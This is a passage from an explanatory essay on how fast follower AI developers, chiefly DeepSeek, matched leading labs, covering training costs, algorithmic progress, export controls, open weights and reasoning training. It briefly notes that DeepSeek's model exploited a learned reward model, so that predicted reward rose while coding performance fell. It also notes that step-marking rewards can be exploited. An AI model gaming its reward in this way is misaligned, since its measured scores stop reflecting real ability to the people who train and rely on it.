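| Pretraining on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| Training it to handle longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| Post-training (fine-tuning and reinforcement learning) | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 |

DeepSeek stated plainly that the total covers only the official run and excludes earlier research and experiments. Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* blames the general reaction to the release, not DeepSeek, for the misreading. The total also excludes salaries and the cost of turning the base model into R1, which DeepSeek later reported as $294,000, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*.

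The cost of small experiments adds up. *Olmo 3* (2025), a paper on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, describes a test to choose the learning rate, the setting that controls how far each training step moves the weights. The test ran four values in parallel, each on 256 GPUs for 36 hours. That took about 36,900 GPU-hours, or $74,000 at $2 an hour, for one setting in one stage of fine-tuning, and was more than seven times the GPU time that DeepSeek listed for all of V3's post-training.

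The estimates at the other extreme count everything DeepSeek owned. In *DeepSeek Debates*, an article for SemiAnalysis, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) were confident that the company had spent well over $500 million on hardware in its history. They put the full cost of its servers at about $1.6 billion, plus $944 million to run them. The $6 million figure is too low for V3, but these outside estimates are too high because the chips had other uses. DeepSeek shared them with High-Flyer, the Chinese hedge fund that founded it, which used them for trading. They also answered users' questions and could train later models.

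Company accounts suggest how much a developer spends on experiments for each dollar it spends on final training runs. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares estimates for OpenAI with figures that two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed when they listed their shares in Hong Kong.

| Company | Research and development computing, about one year | Share spent on final training runs |
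|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

If V3's official run used a similar share of the computing behind it, the computing for the whole effort would have cost $25 million to $58 million. This is only an illustration, since the shares cover all the models a company released in a year, and nobody outside DeepSeek knows its share. MiniMax's share is also uncertain because about 40% of its estimated spending on final runs went to one video model, whose training computation Denain and Wu had to guess.

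The true cost of catching up was therefore probably tens of millions of dollars in computing, plus salaries and a cluster of chips. That was affordable for a successful hedge fund but not for a lone programmer.

### More chips instead of more time

A training run that uses a thousand times as much computation doesn't have to last a thousand times as long, because a developer can use more and faster chips. DeepSeek pretrained V3 on 2,048 GPUs in about 54 days. It used about as many chips as Facebook had used for Go and ran them four times as long. Much faster chips account for most of the remaining difference in computation.

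High training costs can still cause delay if nobody is willing to buy the chips. A superhuman Go program made good publicity, but few people would pay much for one, and Wu relied on GPUs lent by his employer. A language model can answer customers' questions and write software, which many companies will pay for. Cloutier and colleagues estimate that Anthropic's annual recurring revenue now exceeds $65 billion. With that much revenue possible, spending a few hundred million dollars a year for a chance to catch up looks like a reasonable bet.

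The money for training came from several sources. Patel and colleagues report that High-Flyer bought 10,000 A100 GPUs in 2021 and then funded DeepSeek itself, because outside investors doubted that it had a business model. Z.ai and MiniMax sold shares to the public in January 2026. Both spend far less than OpenAI, whose 2024 budget for research computing was 23 times Z.ai's and 35 times MiniMax's.

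Skilled staff were harder to find than money. DeepSeek had about 150 employees in early 2025, according to Patel and colleagues, who also repeat an allegation that it offered promising candidates more than $1.3 million. V3's efficiency depended on engineering that Interconnects judged only three to five other AI laboratories had done well. Even with unlimited money, most companies couldn't have copied GPT-4 quickly. But a handful of capable followers was enough to produce the short lags of 2025 and 2026, and only one of them had to publish its weights for the public to benefit.

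### The computation needed for a given ability falls every year

Developers keep finding ways to train an equally good model with less computation by improving the network's design, the training procedure and the data. Researchers usually call this algorithmic progress, although Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls the term a bit of a misnomer because better data contributes too.

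Published estimates of the speed vary widely. A 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues found that the pretraining computation needed for a fixed level of performance fell about threefold a year between 2012 and 2023, and *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives that study's range as two to six times. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates about 3.5 times from the length of task that models of different sizes can complete. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates about six times, with a range from one (no progress) to 50. The highest figures, 16 to 60 times a year for models from 2023 to 2025, come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI.

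Ho and colleagues' calculation shows why the range is so wide. They assume that a model's ability score C depends on its training computation F as

C = k · ln F + b

where k measures how much ability extra computation buys, and b measures the quality of the developer's methods and data. They estimate k by comparing models of different sizes that a developer trained in the same way. They had enough data for only three such families, all from Meta, and the average k was 0.168. Among frontier models b rose by 0.297 a year, so the computation needed for a fixed score fell each year by a factor of

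e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

Small differences in k change the result greatly because k is in an exponent. The Llama 2 family alone gives a k of 0.20 and a fourfold fall, while Llama 3.1 alone gives a k of 0.12 and a twentyfold fall. If k is lower, computation adds less ability, so better methods must account for more of developers' progress.

Some of the disagreement is about what to measure. The threefold estimate covers only pretraining, so it misses gains from fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. MIRI includes these gains and tracks the models that reached each level most cheaply, which makes its measure more relevant to followers, who care about the cheapest known way to reach a level. When Ho and colleagues tracked the most efficient models instead of the most capable ones, their central estimate rose from sixfold to ninefold a year. Rohin Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher and one of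 their co-authors, agreed in a discussion of MIRI's result that threefold is too low for catching up.

The highest estimates probably overstate the gain. Later developers can tune their models to the tests that researchers use for the comparison. Reasoning models also do more computation each time they answer a question, which training totals don't include. A model that seems to need a fiftieth of the training computation may therefore make up part of the difference with extra computation each time someone uses it.

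Another objection is that small developers may not be able to use much of this progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88% of the measured gains between 2017 and 2023, on a logarithmic scale, to two changes. One was the switch from an older network design, the LSTM, to the transformer, which language models still use. The other was training smaller models on more text. Both save more at larger scales, so some apparent progress in methods may result from companies spending more on computing. Ho and colleagues didn't have enough data to check whether the yearly saving depends on scale.

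Discovering such improvements may also require large computers. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a University of Chicago team's review, which found that the largest past advances took a lot of computation to develop and test. This makes it harder for a small company to overtake the leader by cleverness alone. It is less of an obstacle to catching up, because the company can adopt a method after someone else has used the computation needed to show that it works.

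### How efficiency limits the delay

The yearly saving limits how long a smaller budget can hold a follower back. Suppose that the leader trains a model today and a follower can afford only 1/r as much computation. If the computation needed for that level falls by a factor of g each year, and the follower's budget stays the same, the follower catches up with that model after

ln r / ln g years

If the follower's budget also grows by a factor of h each year, the wait shortens to ln r / (ln g + ln h) years. *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the computation used to train the largest models grows about fivefold a year. The table shows the wait for a follower that starts with a tenth of the leader's computation.

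| Yearly fall in computation needed | Wait if the follower's budget stays fixed | Wait if it grows fivefold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 25 months | 10 months |
| 6 times | 15 months | 8 months |
| 16 times | 10 months | 6 months |
| 60 times | 7 months | 5 months |

A follower with a hundredth of the leader's computation would wait only twice as long as one with a tenth, because the wait depends on the logarithm of the ratio between the leader's computation and the follower's. The formula does not include absolute cost, so a model can cost thousands of times more than a Go program without spreading more slowly, as long as followers can afford a reasonable fraction of what the leader spends.

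The calculation assumes that followers learn the best methods as soon as anyone uses them. The wait is longer if the leader keeps a method secret, and may be shorter if a follower trains on the leader's outputs.

### Training at a fraction of the leader's scale

Followers' models took far less computation to train than leaders' models. Epoch AI estimates that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, took 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Three months later, DeepSeek released an updated R1 that took about an eighth as much computation and scored about the same on the Epoch Capabilities Index (142.2 against 142.0). Kimi K2.5 scored slightly higher than Grok 4, which xAI had released six months earlier and trained with perhaps 86 times as much computation.

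*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) reports that Meta's open model Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million GPU-hours to train, eleven times as many as DeepSeek-V3, and performed no better. Meta's GPUs also had faster connections between them. Patel and colleagues found V3 less surprising because GPT-4o, the model people compared it with, was already more than half a year old.

Better methods cannot have produced all of these differences in the few months between the releases. If the computation fell eightfold every three months, it would fall about 4,000-fold in a year, far more than even MIRI estimates. DeepSeek may already have been using more efficient methods than Anthropic when Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out. Anthropic may also have used computation on abilities that the index doesn't measure well.

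The count of a follower's training computation may also be too low. A model trained on a stronger model's outputs benefits from the computation used to train the stronger model, but the smaller model's total doesn't include it. Ho and colleagues left such models out of their estimate for this reason.

Comparing followers with each other gives a steadier sign of progress. In Epoch AI's table, the open-weight models that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and Alibaba released between May 2025 and January 2026 were all trained with between 4.0 and 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Over that period the score rose from 142.2 for DeepSeek's R1 to 148.2 for Kimi K2.5, about two-thirds of the pace at the frontier, so followers kept improving with only a modest increase in computation. Both scores have wide margins of error, but the rate roughly agrees with Ho and colleagues' estimate that better methods alone would produce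 a little over half of the frontier's yearly gain.

Followers should also need less computing for experiments. Denain and Wu point out that a leader has to test many ideas at large scale, whereas a follower can concentrate on ideas others have shown to work. Published papers, rumours and simply knowing that something is possible all help. If that is right, followers should use a larger share of their computing for final training runs. MiniMax used a larger share than OpenAI, but Z.ai's share was close to OpenAI's. With only three companies and wide margins of error, Denain and Wu consider the evidence inconclusive.

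### The public depends on a few firms

The public can download a rival's model only if the firm publishes the weights, and it can decide this separately for each model. Epoch AI's table records how people could access each one. The scores in brackets are on the same index.

| Developer | Open weights | Online access only |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | gpt-oss-120b, 5 August 2025 (140.8) | GPT-5, 7 August 2025 (150.0) |
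| Alibaba | Qwen3-235B, July 2025 version (145.8) | Qwen3-Max, September 2025 (144.9); Qwen 3.6 Plus, spring 2026 (149.1) |
| Meta | Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 | Muse Spark, April 2026 (155.1) |
| Google DeepMind | Gemma 4 31B, April 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, February 2026 (156.6) |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.5, January 2026 (148.2); Kimi K2.6, April 2026 (151.6) | none listed |

OpenAI became slightly more open in August 2025, but the model it gave away was about nine points weaker than the one it started selling two days later, a gap of about eight months at the frontier's rate of improvement. Meta kept Muse Spark closed after years of publishing its best models. Moonshot restricted the use of Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025 but allowed unrestricted use of its next two models. These decisions apply to particular models, and a company can reverse them with its next release.

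Commercial incentives partly explain the quick spread of language models. A company that trails the leader has little to lose by giving its model away, and may win users who would never have paid for a second-best service. Patel and colleagues thought that DeepSeek was also selling access at cost to gain market share. A company with one of the best models has more to lose by giving it away, because customers will pay for it. Meta fits this pattern, since Muse Spark came out within three points of the best closed model at the time. Moonshot fits it less well, because it promised to publish the weights of Kimi K3 even though that model beat American rivals on some rankings.

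The open-weight lag therefore depends heavily on a few decisions about whether to release model weights. In April 2026, someone who downloaded Kimi K2.6 was about five months behind the frontier. Someone who had only OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b was more than 14 months behind, because that model was weaker than o3-mini, which OpenAI had released in January 2025. If Chinese companies had kept their models closed, the measured lag of four to eight months could have been well over a year, even with the same training costs and skills.

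Superhuman Go also spread partly because a company, Facebook, chose to release its program, but volunteers were already building Leela Zero and could have reached superhuman play without Facebook, though more slowly. Volunteers' computers could play their games separately, whereas chips that train a language model together have to exchange data constantly, which is difficult over home internet connections. Nonprofits can afford to train smaller models. Olmo 3's developers estimate that training their 32-billion-parameter model would cost $2.75 million if the GPUs were rented at $2 an hour each. But the leading open-weight models have about a trillion parameters or more, so if companies stopped publishing them, volunteers and nonprofits would struggle to replace them.

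### Do export controls on chips slow followers down?

The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China. Chinese companies now build the strongest open-weight models, so a policy that slowed them would also delay the release of models that everyone else can download.

People usually cite DeepSeek-V3 as evidence that the chip controls don't work. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* argues that V3 shows the controls can't completely stop a country from building models close to the frontier. DeepSeek combined several methods that save computation, such as a mixture-of-experts network, which uses only some of its weights on each token. Better methods would keep improving models even if a country could get no more chips. The paper also notes that some people doubt DeepSeek's reported training figures. If DeepSeek used more chips than it reported, V3 would be weaker evidence of what a company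 can do without them.

Patel and colleagues instead argue that export controls came too late to keep DeepSeek from getting a good cluster for V3. High-Flyer bought its 10,000 A100s before any restrictions existed. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, which were legal to sell to China until the United States banned them too in 2023. The H20, a further cut-down version, was still on sale there in early 2025, and Nvidia had made over a million of them in nine months. If they are right, DeepSeek's success is weak evidence of what controls could do if they took effect in time. The same analysts thought that DeepSeek had access to about 10,000 H100s, the chip that the H800 replaced for Chinese buyers, so some chips may also have got around the rules.

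DeepSeek's chief executive said that money had never been the company's problem, but that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". He had an interest in seeing the export controls lifted, but his complaint is plausible. Even if controls can't stop a company from training a good model, they can leave it with fewer chips for experiments and for serving customers, and slow down its next model.

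Training compute for Chinese open-weight models stayed near 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, while Epoch AI's estimates for American models rose to 6.6 × 10²⁵ for GPT-5 and 5 × 10²⁶ for Grok 4. This gap is consistent with a compute shortage in China, but a developer may also choose a modest run because the model is cheaper to operate, or because it doesn't need a larger run to catch up. OpenAI, which faced no export controls, used only 4.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP for gpt-oss-120b.

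Chinese models trailed American ones by seven months on average up to the end of 2025. We can't tell from this gap how much the chip controls slowed Chinese companies, because nobody knows how they would have done with unlimited chips. The controls may have had little effect, or Chinese companies might have drawn level without them.

The computation needed to reach a given capability falls each year, which makes that capability harder to keep out of reach. *The Closing Window* (2026), which uses the published range of a 3- to 60-fold fall each year, warns that developers could eventually train dangerous models on clusters too small for governments to monitor, or in the extreme case on a single consumer GPU. If the computation needed fell sixfold each year, a run that needs 2,048 GPUs today would need about 341 next year, 57 the year after and ten the year after that, even if chips got no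 faster. The leader benefits from the same savings, so export controls may keep a country behind the frontier for much longer than they can keep it from reaching any particular level.

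## Did reasoning training spread the way Go self-play did?

Reasoning training spread much as Go self-play did, but somewhat faster. OpenAI announced the first reasoning model in September 2024 without explaining its training method, and 130 days later DeepSeek released a free model with similar maths scores. Facebook released its Go program 196 days after DeepMind published the AlphaGo Zero method. Reasoning training and Go self-play both reward a program for results that a computer can check. But DeepSeek started from a language model that had already cost millions of dollars to train, and its attempt to add AlphaGo's tree search failed.

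### From o1-preview to a free reasoning model

Researchers had known since 2022 that a language model solves more problems if the prompt tells it to think step by step. The programmer Simon Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, described o1 as a specialised extension of that trick. OpenAI announced o1 in *Learning to reason with LLMs* on 12 September 2024 and released an early version, o1-preview, the same day. In OpenAI's tests on the 2024 AIME, a hard exam for American high-school students, its earlier model GPT-4o solved 9% of the problems, o1-preview 45% and o1 74%.

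| Date | Days after o1-preview | Event | What outsiders got |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 September 2024 | 0 | OpenAI announces o1 and releases o1-preview | Use of o1-preview, test scores and a few samples of its reasoning |
| Late November 2024 | about 70–77 | DeepSeek previews R1-Lite, and Alibaba releases QwQ-32B-Preview | Use of R1-Lite, and QwQ's weights |
| 20 January 2025 | 130 | DeepSeek releases R1, and Moonshot announces Kimi k1.5 | R1's weights, and a paper from each company |
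| Late January 2025 | about 135 | Researchers at Berkeley repeat the method on a small scale | A cheap working example |
| 17 September 2025 | 370 | *Nature* publishes the R1 paper | The cost, and more detail about the training |

The blogger morluto points out that DeepSeek and Moonshot announced their models on the same day, so neither could have learned from the other's paper. Both used similarly simple methods. Cottier's distinction between copying and multiple discovery is hard to apply here. Both companies had seen o1, but they also knew the same published research and might have arrived at reasoning models without OpenAI's example.

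Small replications followed within days. Jiayi Pan and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, reported that a model with 3 billion parameters had learned, for less than $30, to solve a puzzle that involves combining a few given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. The model learned this one game rather than reasoning in general, much as hobbyists who ran KataGo's code on a single GPU got a program that played only at the level of a strong amateur.

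There is also evidence that the method works on a larger scale. Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at Hugging Face who refereed DeepSeek's paper for *Nature*, told Scientific American that other laboratories' attempts to replicate the method suggested it was good enough to work by itself. Huan Sun of Ohio State University said in the same article that almost all reinforcement learning on language models in 2025 might have drawn on R1 in some way.

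### How DeepSeek trained R1-Zero

DeepSeek built two models. R1-Zero learned to reason by trial and error alone, and R1 is a more polished version that also learned from written examples. Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe the training of both. R1-Zero started as DeepSeek-V3's base model, which had finished pretraining but had no further training. Its training repeated these steps:

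1. Take 32 questions that have a known answer or a set of tests.
2. Have the current model write 16 separate answers to each question, with its reasoning first and its final answer afterwards.
3. Check each answer with a program. A right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The model can earn a further reward for laying out its response correctly.
4. Compare each answer's reward with the average for its group of 16.
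5. Adjust the model's weights so that the text of above-average answers becomes more likely and the text of below-average answers less likely.

DeepSeek calls this method group relative policy optimization (GRPO). An answer's score in step 4 is

A = (r − mean) / std

where r is the answer's reward, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the rewards for all 16 answers. If every answer has the right layout, only correctness matters, and the scores are as follows:

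| Right answers out of 16 | Score of each right answer | Score of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 |
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 12 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 16 | 0 | none |

A rare success on a hard question changes the model a lot, and so does a rare mistake on an easy one. If all 16 answers are right or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from the question. DeepSeek also limited how much each update could change the model, and penalised it for drifting too far from a recent copy of itself.

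An older method, PPO, trains a second network, usually about as large as the model itself, to predict how well an answer will turn out. GRPO uses the group average instead, which saves memory and computation. In DeepSeek's comparison on maths problems, PPO did almost as well after careful tuning, so these savings were GRPO's main advantage.

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 updates of 512 answers each, or about 5.3 million answers in total. It first capped each answer at 32,768 tokens and doubled the cap after about 8,200 updates. Answer lengths and scores both then jumped. Nobody had shown the model how to check its work, but words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as common during training.

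However, a model's reasoning steps may be unsound even when its answer is correct. Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University, who refereed the paper, told Science News that the training rewards every token in a correct answer, including any dead ends (*A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models doesn't provide all the answers*). Unsound steps matter less for measuring spread, since people compare a follower with a leader mainly by their results.

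### Gains on maths and on software

R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. The table compares both new models with the December 2024 version of o1 and with DeepSeek-V3, the ordinary chat model built on the same base. Scores are percentages, except for the ratings from Codeforces, a programming contest site.

| Test | DeepSeek-V3 | R1-Zero | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
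| AIME 2024 | 39.2 | 77.9 | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| Chinese maths olympiad 2024 | 43.2 | 88.1 | 78.8 | not tested |
| GPQA, graduate-level science | 59.1 | 75.8 | 71.5 | 75.7 |
| Codeforces rating | 1,134 | 1,444 | 2,029 | 2,061 |
| SWE-bench Verified, real software bugs | 42.0 | 43.2 | 49.2 | 48.9 |

DeepSeek ran these tests itself but took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports. The AIME questions were also public before July 2024, when the base model's training data ends. DeepSeek removed matching passages from the data but concedes that its filter could miss paraphrases. The Chinese olympiad is better evidence because DeepSeek says it came after the cutoff. R1-Zero still scored twice as high as V3 on it.

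DeepSeek matched OpenAI's September 2024 level in maths after 130 days, or 4.3 months. Users seemed to agree that R1 was close. Four days after its release, it shared first place with o1 and a Google model in a ranking by users' votes, adjusted for style. But R1 was well behind o1-preview on the tests that Cloutier and colleagues chose, and the lag there was 8.5 months, until an update caught up.

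If Facebook's claim for its retrained program is right, the lag at AlphaGo Zero's level was about 16 months. On that basis, reasoning training spread about twice as fast by the stricter measure and nearly four times as fast by maths scores alone.

### R1-Zero and AlphaGo Zero

Sequoia Capital's web page for its interview *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team* calls o1 the most general combination so far of language models with AlphaGo-style reinforcement learning. OpenAI has not published enough to test this description, but DeepSeek has published enough to compare R1-Zero with AlphaGo Zero.

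| | AlphaGo Zero | R1-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Random weights | A model pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens |
| Practice | Games against itself | A fixed set of questions with known answers or tests |
| Reward | Win or loss | Right or wrong, plus a reward for layout |
| Search during training | 1,600 playouts a move | None |
| Feedback | A better move to copy at each turn, and the result | One score for the whole answer |
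| Amount of practice | 4.9 million games in three days | About 5.3 million answers in eight days |

The most important difference is how much skill the model needed at the start. AlphaGo Zero could start with no skill because its opponent was equally weak, which gave it a fair chance of winning. R1-Zero had no opponent, so it needed some chance of answering correctly before it could learn anything. If a model solves a problem 15.6% of the time, it has a 93% chance of getting at least one of its 16 attempts right. That chance falls to 15% at a success rate of 1%, and to under 2% at 0.1%.

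DeepSeek first tried its reasoning training on two smaller models, with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters. Their AIME scores hardly improved, and their answers became repetitive as they grew longer. The training brought large gains only when DeepSeek moved to models with 32 billion parameters or more.

Size was not the only factor, though. DeepSeek also ran the method on Alibaba's Qwen2-Math, a 7-billion-parameter model specialised in maths, which scored 22.3% on the AIME, compared with 9.3% for GPT-4o. Guo and colleagues don't explain why this model succeeded where the other small ones failed. Pretraining on maths probably made it more likely to find right answers by chance.

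Pretraining therefore did for R1-Zero what an evenly matched opponent did for AlphaGo Zero. V3's base model had been trained on a large amount of maths and code, so it could already write some correct steps, and reinforcement learning made them more common. R1-Zero started with human knowledge, and "Zero" means only that DeepSeek gave it no worked solutions to imitate.

A model can also exhaust a fixed set of questions, whereas self-play in Go stays hard because the opponent improves as fast as the player. Once R1-Zero could answer a question correctly 16 times out of 16, it could learn nothing more from that question. DeepSeek's practice questions include 26,000 in maths, 22,000 in science, 15,000 logic puzzles and at least 17,000 programming tasks. To go further, a developer has to find or write harder questions with answers that a program can check. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs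 because it is hard to tell whether they are correct.

R1-Zero's reasoning was also hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. A Go program can be useful without explaining its moves, but DeepSeek wanted a product whose reasoning people could follow. To make R1, it went back to the base model, fine-tuned it on a few thousand readable examples, and repeated the reinforcement learning with a reward for staying in one language. It then fine-tuned the model on about 800,000 examples and ran a final round of reinforcement learning that also rewarded helpful and harmless answers. *Nature*'s referees thus assessed a recipe with several stages, of which only the R1-Zero part closely resembles AlphaGo Zero.

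The final round shows how much the method depends on reliable rewards. To reward helpfulness, DeepSeek trained a second model to predict which answer a judge would prefer. When the main model trained on these predictions for longer, the predicted reward kept rising but its performance on Codeforces fell, so DeepSeek used them for only the last 400 of the round's 1,700 updates. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, explains that DeepSeek could add such rewards only after earlier stages had made the model's reasoning robust.

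### What the $294,000 paid for

DeepSeek first gave a cost for R1 in its September 2025 *Nature* paper. The January version had no such figure, according to CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train*. The *Nature* paper's supplement breaks the cost down, assuming an Nvidia H800 GPU rents for $2 an hour.

| Item | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Training R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
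| Generating examples for fine-tuning | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Training R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

The figures are consistent with the training times. DeepSeek used 512 GPUs for about 198 hours on R1-Zero (101,000 GPU-hours) and for roughly 80 hours on R1 (41,000 GPU-hours).

The table has no separate line for the fine-tuning runs, but they cost too little for this to matter much. The 800,000 examples average about 5,400 tokens each, so two or three passes through them come to 9 to 13 billion tokens. At the speed of V3's pretraining, that takes about 1,500 to 2,300 GPU-hours, or less than $5,000.

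The total also leaves out larger costs. One is the base model, whose official run DeepSeek had priced at about $6 million. Others are the trial runs on a 30-billion-parameter model, which used older A100 chips, the failed attempts on smaller models, and the staff who checked and rewrote examples. So $294,000 is the cost of repeating a proven recipe on an existing base model.

DeepSeek had published V3's weights, so anyone could get such a base model free. A company with the necessary engineers could then complete the last step to a reasoning model for a tenth of what Huang estimated AlphaGo Zero's three-day run cost. That was still about eight times what KataGo's run would have cost at an illustrative rental price. Thousands of companies could afford this last step, but few individuals could.

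R1-Zero's training run cost about four cents per answer, while AlphaGo Zero's cost about 61 cents per game at Huang's prices. The comparison is rough because the prices are for different chips in different years, but it reflects a difference in how the two systems learned. Much of AlphaGo Zero's expense came from search, since a game of 211 moves with 1,600 playouts per move needs about 340,000 runs of the network.

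### Why tree search did not carry over

DeepSeek tried to copy AlphaGo more closely. It had the model divide its answers into marked steps so that a tree search could explore different continuations of each step. A value model, the counterpart of AlphaGo's value network, estimated how promising each partial answer was. DeepSeek trained both models on the answers the search found, and planned to repeat the cycle until they became strong, as AlphaGo had.

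The cycle did not work at scale. Guo and colleagues say that text offers far more continuations than a board game. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10 billion pairs of tokens, while Go takes four moves to reach about 17 billion possible sequences of moves. DeepSeek limited how many continuations the search could try at each step, but it then sometimes got stuck on mediocre solutions.

The number of options can't be the whole explanation, because AlphaGo's policy network ignored most legal moves and a language model gives most tokens almost no chance. The value model seems to have been the harder problem. A Go network can learn to judge positions by working back from nearly finished games, but a half-written solution to a maths problem may contain an error that the model corrects a page later. Guo and colleagues make this point about PPO, whose second network also has to predict a result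 from an unfinished answer.

DeepSeek also tried rewarding individual steps instead of only the final answer, which would have given the model more feedback per attempt. But it's often unclear where one step of an argument ends and whether the step is right. People are too slow to mark millions of steps, and a model trained to mark them makes mistakes that the model being rewarded can exploit. Moonshot avoided both step-by-step rewards and value models for Kimi k1.5.

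Guo and colleagues note that these failures don't show that tree search can't work for language, and they found that search can help a finished model answer questions if a value model is already available. A cruder form of search also helps. OpenAI's o1 solved 74% of AIME problems with one attempt at each, 83% when it took the most common of 64 answers, and 93% when a learned scoring function picked the best of 1,000. But AlphaGo's use of search to produce training targets has not carried over to language models.

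### A published method and a secret one

Facebook took about six and a half months to follow DeepMind's published method, while DeepSeek took a little over four to follow OpenAI's secret one. If publication had determined the speed, Facebook would have been faster.

OpenAI said it had used large-scale reinforcement learning on the model's chain of thought, and that results kept improving with more of this training and more time to think. It also showed a few samples of the model's reasoning. It did not release the algorithm, the rewards, the training questions or, for ordinary use, the raw reasoning. Users saw only a summary of the reasoning, and OpenAI listed "competitive advantage" among its reasons for hiding the raw version.

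This was probably enough to be useful to DeepSeek, because it already had most of the ingredients. Its researchers had published GRPO in a maths paper in early 2024, months before o1-preview, and V3's base model was finished by December. Its experiment with Qwen2-Math may also predate o1, though DeepSeek's wording could also mean that only Qwen2-Math itself did. If the experiment came first, DeepSeek had already seen the method work on a small scale when OpenAI announced o1.

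Knowing that something can be done is worth most when trying it is expensive. Suppose a project would cost $10 million and return $30 million if it succeeded. A company that puts the chance of success at 20% expects to get back $6 million and won't start. If a rival's success raises that estimate to 60%, the expected return is $18 million and the company goes ahead. R1-Zero's training run cost only $202,000, and a company that already had the base model might have risked that much without any demonstration. So o1 probably did less to make DeepSeek willing to pay for the run than to persuade it to put more staff and chips on an idea it already had.

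Even with the announcement, DeepSeek had to find out for itself that tree search and step-by-step rewards didn't help. A published method would have saved that effort, so OpenAI's secrecy may have delayed DeepSeek by some weeks. The paper doesn't date these experiments, so nobody outside DeepSeek can tell how long the delay was.

Go's lag was longer partly because followers started later. Facebook set out to reproduce AlphaGo Zero in early 2018 and took about four months, roughly as long as DeepSeek had after o1-preview. In both cases, a capable company with enough chips needed a few months once it was trying. But in late 2024 several companies were already working on language models for commercial reasons and could change direction at once, whereas few companies had a Go team ready in October 2017.

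Four reasoning models from three Chinese companies appeared between 20 November and 20 January. The timing suggests a common cause, which could be OpenAI's demonstration or base models becoming good enough for this kind of training. In either case, keeping a method secret gives little protection if the method is simple and the other ingredients are widely available. Secrecy might last longer if the method relies on many small tricks or on data that followers can't get.

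In Go, the leader published the method and a follower published the program. In reasoning, DeepSeek published both. It released R1's weights and described how it trained the model, but the code it released only runs the model, and it did not publish its training data with the paper. From January 2025, later followers could copy DeepSeek's method instead of guessing at OpenAI's. Kambhampati told Science News that DeepSeek "basically showed its hand".

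### Longer tasks with tools

R1 improved least in software engineering, where it solved 49.2% of the bugs in the SWE-bench Verified test, compared with 42.0% for V3. Guo and colleagues explain that testing a bug fix takes so long that DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on such tasks. R1 also couldn't use tools such as a search engine or a calculator.

If each of R1-Zero's 5.3 million answers had needed ten minutes of testing, testing would have taken roughly 890,000 machine-hours. To finish in the same 198 hours, DeepSeek would have needed about 4,500 machines running continuously. With two-hour tests, it would have needed about 54,000. Developers can reduce the load by using fewer attempts or by letting the model continue training while tests run, which DeepSeek proposed for later versions.

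Leaders moved to long tasks of this kind in 2025 and 2026, training models to work as agents that write code, run it and react to the results. By Cloutier and colleagues' measure, the lag between leaders and followers shrank from the reasoning era to the agent era, though it should have grown if difficult checking slowed followers more than leaders. Neither CAISI's 2026 tests nor Epoch AI's latest figure for hacking tasks puts the lag above about eight months.

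Followers have therefore roughly kept pace, although the 130-day lag in maths looks like the best case. Slow checking delays the leader as much as the follower, and a company can build software training environments from public code, as DeepSeek did when it turned real bug reports into practice questions for R1. Evaluators also rely on tasks that a program can mark, so the results are weaker evidence about work that a program can't mark.

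These lags also don't show how followers kept up. They may have built their own environments and run their own reinforcement learning, as DeepSeek did for maths. They may also have trained on records of a leader's model doing the same tasks, which would let them skip much of the slow checking.

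## How much of catching up comes from copying the leader's outputs?

Copying probably saves trailing language model developers several months, but nobody has measured the saving well. The most detailed estimate is that Chinese developers would trail American ones by about 13 months, instead of six or seven, if they couldn't train on American models' outputs. That estimate relies heavily on experiments with a single model. Trailing Go developers could copy too, and some did, but the best free program of 2019 learned without copying anyone.

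### Copying in Go

After AlphaGo beat Ke Jie in May 2017, DeepMind published 50 games that the program had played against itself. Professionals found them fascinating, but they were of little use for training a network. At about 211 moves each, they contain some 10,500 positions, whereas KataGo's 2019 run trained on 241 million. They also contain only 50 results, each of which is weak evidence about the quality of any one move.

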